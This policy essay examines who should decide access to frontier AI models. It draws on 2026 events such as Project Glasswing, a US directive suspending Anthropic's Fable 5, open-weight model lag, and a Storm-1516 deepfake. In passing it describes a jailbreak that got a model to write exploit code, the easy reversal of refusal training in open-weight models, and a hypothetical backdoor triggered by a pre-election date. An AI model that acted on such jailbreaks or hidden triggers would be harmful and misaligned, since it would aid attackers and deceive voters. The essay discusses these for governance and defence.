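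For people who depend on anonymity, vetting can do much more harm than wasting their time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), a paper on coordinated groups of AI agents, supports stronger evidence of who or what is behind an account, but warns that real-identity rules can endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. It also notes that millions of people online have no identification, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic may keep a scan of a consumer's ID, a photo or video, and a template of the face. A provider that checked political users this way would hold the identities and facial data of a government's critics.

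The policy Techzine describes applies to consumers, not to business or API customers. That is the wrong way round for vetting political users, because a dissident is more likely to use the consumer app and a firm with several hundred personas is more likely to use the API.

An intermediary, such as a press-freedom organisation that already knows the dissident, could vouch for the account much as a university vouches for a biologist. The provider would not need the dissident's name. The intermediary would then hold a list of names that could endanger the people on it, but it may protect them better than an AI company would, and it can look at their work instead of their passports. It would also have to decide whom to trust, and a state could set up an intermediary of its own.

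Staying neutral between parties would be difficult even with identical rules for everyone. Suppose one side of a dispute organises through old registered associations, of which 90% pass, and the other through informal groups, of which 60% pass. The provider would then approve one side at 1.5 times the rate of the other without having looked at anyone's opinions. Identical rules can also disadvantage the large parties. AlgoSoc points out that centrist parties accounted for 70% or more of spending on Meta's political ads in Germany and Denmark before the EU ban, so they had the most advertising to lose, though they also had better access to television, print and billboards.

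Any pattern of this kind would bring accusations of bias. American conservatives already accuse AI companies of it, as Tech Policy Press notes. A provider could respond by publishing how many applicants it had accepted and rejected in each country, and why. Outsiders could then see whether new charities or exile groups fail unusually often. But to show that it rejects the left and the right equally, the provider would have to record which side each applicant is on.

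## Who should decide who gets access?

Whoever approves some political groups and rejects others will have to justify their right to choose. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government had a similar argument over models that are unusually good at breaking into computers.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them for attacks.

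Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026) to give defenders a head start. It picked 11 launch partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Open-source maintainers could apply. Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target, but its announcement gave no criteria that other companies could use to check whether they qualified.

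Late that month, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after working with its partners and the government for several weeks, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

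Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people at risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whose software to fix first, but it favours large organisations. A small hospital would have to wait for its suppliers to fix their products.

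### The June directive

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

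Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, they were one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to give them to any foreign national, including its own employees, in the United States or abroad. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

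An administration official gave the government's reasons for the directive in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said that another company had reported a jailbreak, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. But the directive contained no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

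The other company was Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

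The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to new models.

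OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. That month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had begun to decide which organisations got the newest models, which the companies had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

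The White House completed its voluntary framework in August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

### Companies, governments or an independent body

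David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, is a prominent opponent of government limits on access. In June he warned that departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy would put the United States at risk in the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a licensing regime "behind closed doors" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

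Sacks and Thierer mainly object to government control, which leaves the choice with developers by default. The argument for letting developers decide is that they know their systems best. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before outsiders did. After the directive, it took less than three weeks to examine Amazon's finding, compare it with what other models could do and train a fix.

A company that knows what its model can do still has to decide who should have it. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. They run so much of the world's software that they would belong on almost any list of partners. But a smaller company that Anthropic left out can't know whether commercial ties affected the choice, and has no outside body to ask for a second opinion.

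Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticised the June order for leaving release decisions to companies, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models, because the public can question such an agency more easily than it can question the security services. Even Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Cyberattacks hurt many people who never chose the model or the software involved, and governments may know of threats that they can't describe to a company.

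The strongest objection to government control over access is that a government can use it for other purposes. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the directive arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to terms that could allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amazon's report offers another explanation for the directive, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation. But when the government gives no specific reasons, a company can't easily tell a security measure from a punishment.

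In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects that a US administration with authority over frontier models would eventually use it as leverage in unrelated disputes. He also points out that the NSA might want to exploit a software flaw before others can fix it, which would give it a reason to delay defenders' access. This is speculation about motives, but the NSA's director does decide which models the order covers.

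RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues for common standards, with published criteria and some recourse for those who are refused access. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand information and evaluate models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. Toh and Jain want regulators or independent bodies to run access tiers. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such projects, but it didn't propose handing over its own decisions.

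An independent body would still need criteria, and somebody would have to write them and appoint its members. If it gave priority to organisations that protect the public, a hospital chain would qualify, but it is less clear whether the cybersecurity agency of a government that jails journalists should. If that depended on how democratic the country was, the body would have to rule on countries where people are fighting over that very question. The body would also depend on developers for technical information, and RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

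Dividing the job among several institutions may work better than giving it to one. Developers could report what a model can do, legislators could set the criteria for access, and an independent panel could hear complaints. A government could still stop a release in an emergency, provided it had to justify the decision to a court soon afterwards.

### When the applicants are campaigners

Unlike a company that can still fix its software after waiting six weeks for a security model, a campaign can't make up lost time after election day.

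Suppose a provider ran a Glasswing for politics and gave 50 trusted organisations early access to a much more persuasive model. If it chose them by size, it would admit the large parties and exclude a small voting-rights group. If it chose organisations it already knew, it would favour those based in cities where they could meet the provider's staff. Either rule could help one side without anyone at the company intending it. The losing side would probably assume the bias was deliberate, especially if the provider kept its criteria secret.

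Sometimes the provider has a direct stake in the outcome. If a ballot measure to restrict data centres set residents against a business coalition, a provider that builds data centres would be deciding whether its own opponents could use the model. It might decide honestly, but the residents would have no way to check.

A provider can avoid choosing between campaigns by giving them all the same model and acting only on their conduct, which is roughly what Anthropic now does in politics. OpenAI's ban on campaigning also avoids the choice, although its exemptions for approved partners could require it to choose after all. To enforce their rules, both companies still have to choose which suspicious accounts to investigate first.

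A government that decided who received the best models for finding weaknesses in a network could hurt its opponents without banning them from anything. It could approve the ruling party's software supplier in a week and leave the opposition's application unanswered. The hacktivist who broke into European political organisations showed how exposed such organisations are. The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with access to defensive tools, but it doesn't mention political parties.

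Nobody has published evidence that the Trump administration has used its list against domestic opponents. But a list that one official can change at any time, under criteria that the public can't see, would make such abuse easy and hard to prove. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies know little about how to get into the trusted-partner programme, so a rejected applicant would have trouble showing that it was treated differently from others. Even approved organisations would have a reason to avoid annoying the government, since it could remove them from the list.

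Early government access creates a smaller risk. An incumbent's officials could get a model 30 days before the opposition and might be tempted to use it for campaign work. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly requires secure facilities and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Those logs would help if someone outside the government could read them.

### Bias inside the model

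Fair access rules offer no protection if insiders have biased the model toward one side. Every campaign would get the same product, but it would argue better for that side, and voters who asked it neutral questions would get slanted answers.

An employee with the right permissions could bias a chatbot by editing its standing instructions. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing, because users often extract such instructions, and xAI publishes Grok's. A bias trained into the model and tied to a trigger would be harder to detect. For example, the model could behave normally until its instructions contained a date in the month before an election, so a test run months earlier would find nothing wrong.

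The effect on votes is uncertain, since conversations with a model have seldom changed how people planned to vote. As an invented example, suppose that 10 million people asked a biased model about an election and one in 500 switched sides. Those 20,000 voters would change the margin between the candidates by 40,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. This would rarely matter if the voters were spread across a large country, but it could decide the result if they all lived in one close state.

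A government that can suspend a company's best product could also ask for friendlier answers about the government's record in return for lifting the suspension. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, which makes developers easier to pressure. An owner or senior executive with strong political views could get the same result without any threat.

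Anthropic's published test of even-handedness is a useful start because anyone can repeat it. To catch a hidden trigger, outside testers would also have to run such tests throughout a campaign, from ordinary accounts the company couldn't recognise. They could ask the model for the best case for each side of the same measure, and have people who don't know which model wrote the answers compare their quality. The tests should include long conversations, since a bias invisible in one answer may show up over twenty answers.

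### Criteria, reasons and appeals

No provider appears to offer political users the full set of protections that these risks call for. Some have partial versions, mostly in cybersecurity.

| Safeguard | Closest existing practice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic lists the documents it wants from security testers | The US government's framework for early access is secret |
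| Equal treatment of parties | Anthropic publishes its even-handedness test | The test covers answers, not bans or exemptions |
| Reasons for refusal | Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5 | A notice doesn't explain a rejected application or a closed account |
| Appeal | Rejected applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme can reapply after seven days | The same company decides again |
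| Outside audit | US and UK government institutes test models and safeguards | They don't check who gets access or who loses it |

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest of these measures to adopt. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition has called on the White House to release its framework. Some secrecy about that framework is defensible, because the tests may reveal which attacks the government fears most. A provider has much less reason to hide how it would choose which campaigns get access.

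Providers have a reason to limit what they tell users whom they refuse. If the marketing firm learned that a shared payment card had exposed it, it would use different cards next time. But the provider could tell the user which rule it applied and show the evidence only to an independent reviewer. Users resent hidden restrictions, as Anthropic learned when it launched Fable 5. It initially obscured when it was applying some safeguards and apologised after researchers objected, Fortune reports.

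Appeals also have to be fast. If a provider closes a group's account 20 days before a vote and the review takes two weeks, a group that wins its appeal has only six days left to use the account. The provider could restore limited access during the review, enough to write leaflets but not to run hundreds of fake accounts. This would help an innocent group a good deal, but it would help a firm that runs fake personas much less.

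Auditors would need the case files as well as the number of bans on each side. Suppose a provider banned 60 accounts that supported one party and 30 that supported its rival. The first party's supporters may have broken the rules more often. To find out, auditors could remove the names of parties and candidates from the files and ask reviewers to decide each case again. If the reviewers upheld 57 of the 60 bans and 28 of the 30, the bans themselves would look fair.

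The provider could still have been lenient towards the rival's supporters, and a review of the bans would not show this. The auditor would also need a sample of accounts that the provider flagged but did not ban. If reviewers would have banned 4 out of 40 such accounts on the first side and 20 out of 40 on the second, the provider favoured the second side, intentionally or not.

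## What limits political misuse when refused users can go elsewhere?

A marketing firm that loses its AI account still has a client to satisfy and can get the same kind of help elsewhere. How much this hinders the firm depends on how good the alternatives are and whether anyone else can stop its invented residents from reaching voters.

### Ways round a refusal

A firm refused by one provider could open an account with another, which may have different rules and no record of the firm's past. It could also go through a reseller, which buys access to AI models and sells it under its own name. Criminals can use stolen credentials. Anthropic describes extortionists who used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. In each case the requests still run on a provider's computers, so some company has a chance to notice the pattern and cut the user off.

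Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone can copy the released parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but they consider such terms hard to enforce. The UK AI Security Institute adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse. In its tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but answered after a few repeat attempts. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

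Honest users can also run a model on their own computers. An anti-corruption group that does this can search a leaked archive without sending it to a foreign company, and no provider can close its account a week before the vote. But the group needs someone who can set the model up, which a group of four volunteers may not have.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to measure how many days open-weight models lag. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only publicly available models, so the laboratories' private models may be further ahead.

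Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. One possible reason for the difference is that some developers tune their models to the public tests.

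Barry reports the lag for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That is a long time in this field. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long. Defenders can also use the frontier model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them with the lagging one.

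Persuasion is different because older models were already good at it, and voters can't be patched against it as software can be against an attack. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 comparison of four commercial chatbots with short campaign videos. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, and a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, while the estimate for a video, adjusted from an earlier study, was about 6. The comparison favors the chatbots, since a conversation takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and it doesn't measure how long the effects last.

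General ability did not reliably predict which chatbot persuaded best. Grok 4 scores almost ten points higher than GPT-4.1 on Epoch AI's index, a bigger difference than the average gap between open and closed models, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores higher than both on that index. Chen and colleagues still conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models more persuasive, so an operator who settles for an older model may lose some persuasiveness. But the chatbots never refused to argue the assigned side, which suggests that a user who wants only good arguments has little need to get around refusals.

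The lag matters more for a campaign that software runs from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's test of covert campaigning. It is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. That index is general, so it can't show whether Kimi would do as well on the campaign test. If it would, a few companies had sole control of that ability for about two months, from the release of Fable 5.1 to the release of Kimi's weights.

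### Would a serious operator use a provider at all?

In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) thinks professional operators may prefer models they run themselves. He accepts that frontier models produce better text, but says their providers can easily detect or disrupt an operation. His earlier paper says discovery could reveal an operation's aims and targets as well as stop it. In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, the version on his own site, he goes further and says real operations would probably not use the big vendors' frontier models.

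Olejnik supports this by testing four small models with eight political personas and 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum. The models wrote 11,520 replies on ordinary hardware, and the persona instructions affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When answering a counter-argument, the models stuck more closely to the persona's ideology and produced more extreme content. Olejnik did not test whether the replies would persuade anyone, and one of the four models graded all the replies, including its own.

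At least one important operation fits his prediction. Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian group that spreads invented news through a network of websites called CopyCop. The security company Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of Meta's small Llama 3 model that the network was probably running on its own machines. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) then examined 2,646 of the network's French articles from 84 websites. They had seven models rewrite the articles, on the principle that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing. The results supported the Llama 3 finding and suggested that the network had also used models from the French company Mistral.

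The same study shows that an operator can avoid a provider's records and still leave evidence. Articles on 50 of the 84 sites contained traces of the instructions to the model. One still included a ten-point checklist in which the model confirmed that it had condemned President Macron and written positively about Putin.

Many other operators used commercial services anyway. Anthropic's September report describes accounts working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies that used Claude even though it was blocked in Iran. They had it write operating manuals, plan campaigns and adapt government bulletins into six languages, which Anthropic thinks would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. An operator with that much work may accept some risk of discovery in return for a better model that somebody else maintains. The report makes it hard to defend the claim in Olejnik's 2025 paper that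 nobody had observed a confirmed state actor running a significant operation through a provider's servers.

Nobody can tell from the providers' reports how common each choice is, because operators who use only private models never appear in them.

### What access control buys

For a determined user, then, access control mostly adds cost and delay. The marketing firm has to find new accounts or hire someone to run a model. If it loses its account three weeks before a vote and needs two weeks to rebuild its tools, it has one week left. The same delay would hardly matter in the middle of an ordinary year.

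The other benefit is the evidence that operators leave in a provider's records, which investigators can match with accounts and websites elsewhere. A provider that cuts users off at the first suspicion gets less of this evidence than one that watches them for a few days, but waiting lets the operation continue. Very strict controls might also push the more careful operators towards private models, where no provider sees them.

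Honest groups that lose access face some of the same difficulties. A party can assign an engineer to replace a lost service, while a small reform group may go without. Providers therefore have good reason to reserve bans for deception and other harmful conduct, where the delay is useful.

### The adaptation buffer

Such delays provide what Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

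Toner observes that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that wants to restrict the most advanced systems can therefore focus on a few enormous computing clusters, but keeping one dangerous ability out of circulation means controlling more and more computers, eventually including gaming laptops. Toner compares this to needing less uranium each year to build a nuclear bomb, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. She thinks trying to control so many computers would become both invasive and ineffective.

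She would therefore use the buffer for defence, for example by helping infrastructure operators rework their security and building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them. She also supports limited delays to open releases and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, because both lengthen the buffer. She acknowledges that the buffer could still run out before defences are ready if AI advances very quickly or if hospitals and power companies turn out to be too slow.

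Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. The case for tighter control is strongest where a single successful attack could kill a great many people, because adapting afterwards would be too late. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI also argues that developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because defenders adapt too slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

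Recent evidence supports him on speed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found the flaws and written the fixes, but they were still too slow. On the other side, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that his company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach.

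Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers release a model's weights only after showing they can manage the risks, while governments prepare society for the models that become available anyway. This would work better if most countries adopted it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure, so American limits alone would leave the strongest open-weight model available. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours openness, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

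In politics, the case for tightly controlling access to models holds for hacking, because a delay of a few months gives a party time to secure its membership database. The case is much weaker for persuasion. Open-weight models are already good enough at it, so most of that delay has gone, and a developer can't remove a model's ability to write a convincing letter without ruining the model for everyone. Defending against misuse in persuasion means acting on what people do with the text, pictures and videos once they have them.

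### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man who claimed to be a former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video was probably AI-generated. The research firm Graphika and others linked it to Storm-1516, a group that had spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

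The man whose identity the video used told the fact-checkers at Lead Stories that he wasn't the person in it. Their article, *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), appeared the day after the video. By then, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

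Vetting users would not have stopped this. Storm-1516 probably runs its own text models already, and it could have hired an actor to play the student. A video tool that refused to imitate real people might have caused it some trouble, but that rule applies to everyone and doesn't depend on vetting. The people who got the false answer from Gemini or Copilot might well have been ordinary voters checking a rumour, and any vetting scheme would have let them in.

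The chatbots failed because nobody had yet published a reliable answer. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that chatbots tell users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. Such warnings would have helped here, with little inconvenience to anyone who wanted the facts. They could slow down honest reformers, though, because a true exposé by a small anti-corruption group may also have only one source on its first day. A chatbot could still report that the group has made the accusation and that nobody else has confirmed it.

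### Acting on conduct

Social networks can remove fake accounts no matter which model wrote the posts, and they have evidence that AI providers lack. Shalev (2026) reports in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a partisan newsletter, that the account had existed since September under a stolen name and that 15 bots shared the video at once. X presumably had records of both. The account was suspended, but too late to keep people from seeing the video. In January, Olejnik knew of no platform or government agency that systematically identified large operations run with AI.

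Removing accounts for their behaviour is easier on dissidents than requiring everyone to show a passport, but it sometimes hurts honest groups. Forty real members who post the same appeal within ten minutes look much like forty fake ones, so a reform group needs a quick way to show that its members are real.

AI companies, social networks and investigators can also share indicators, the technical traces that connect one part of an operation to another. Anthropic gave other companies the web addresses of the French agency's fake newsrooms and an identifier linking them all to one account. A social network can then block links to the sites even if the agency moves to a private model. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer, so sharing can work, but one published success doesn't show how often it does.

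In the United States, government used to contribute more to this exchange. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened before the midterms. Shared indicators harm honest groups only when a list is wrong. If a reform group rents space on the same server as a fake news site, several companies could block it over that shared address. Companies should therefore treat such a match as a reason to investigate, and they should remove old entries from the lists.

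Requiring sponsors to be disclosed counters the deception that a front organisation depends on. It would catch the marketing firm if somebody checked who paid for the campaign, and it lets voters discount a message from an interested party. But it doesn't stop a named sponsor from misleading voters. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI-generated attack ads in the same Senate race that distorted Talarico's words and positions, even though the conservative non-profit behind them put its name to them. A foreign group like Storm-1516 will ignore the rule.

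Disclosure can also be dangerous for reformers. A large donor to an opposition group in a hostile country may lose a business licence, or worse, if their name becomes public. A spending threshold would exempt groups that print a few hundred leaflets, and a regulator could keep the names of vulnerable donors confidential in places where people can trust it.

Provenance marks are records attached to a file that show how it was made. As Ahmed explains, California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to provide these records for the images they generate, along with free public tools for detecting synthetic media. The marks can expose a fake made with a commercial image generator if nobody removes them. They are much less useful against fakes from a private model or a real video of an actor, and they don't help with the contractor's 300 letters, which are text.

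The early evidence is discouraging. After the act took effect, the Brennan Center gave AI-generated images to chatbots, which still failed to recognise them. This matters because many voters would ask a chatbot whether an image is real, though it is only indirect evidence about dedicated detection tools. An honest group loses little if its poster is marked as AI-generated. The mark should identify the tool, not the person, because a whistleblower may need to publish a picture without being traced. People may also assume an unmarked image is genuine, or distrust a real photograph from an old phone because it has no record attached.

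Election-law penalties reach people who stay within a court's jurisdiction. Political consultants have businesses and reputations to lose, so the threat of prosecution should deter some of them from sending voters a false election date, although any penalty may come long after the vote. Foreign operators have much less to fear. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT for covertly funding a US company, according to the Justice Department announcement cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. The indictment exposed the scheme, but Russian operations continued, and Storm-1516 tried an earlier tactic again two years later.

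How much such laws burden reformers depends on what they forbid. A ban on lying about polling dates or threatening voters hardly affects an honest campaign, but a general ban on false political information lets an incumbent take critics to court over a disputed statistic. A small group may then give up because it can't afford a lawyer, even if it would win.

Help for election offices and civic groups shortens the time a false claim goes unanswered, though it doesn't catch anyone. An election office with enough staff can correct a false polling date within an hour, which gives chatbots accurate information to repeat. An election office couldn't have answered the accusation against Talarico, because that took reporters who could find the man in question. Support for local news and fact-checking would help in such cases. The same money can also pay for the security work that Toner recommends,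 such as protecting a small party's membership records from a hacker using an open-weight model.

The evidence for this kind of help is mostly indirect. The Talarico case shows what happened before a rebuttal was widely available, but it doesn't show how many voters a faster rebuttal would have reached. Still, this help is the only one of these measures that gives honest reform groups something they can use themselves, provided that the government funding it doesn't reserve the money for its allies.
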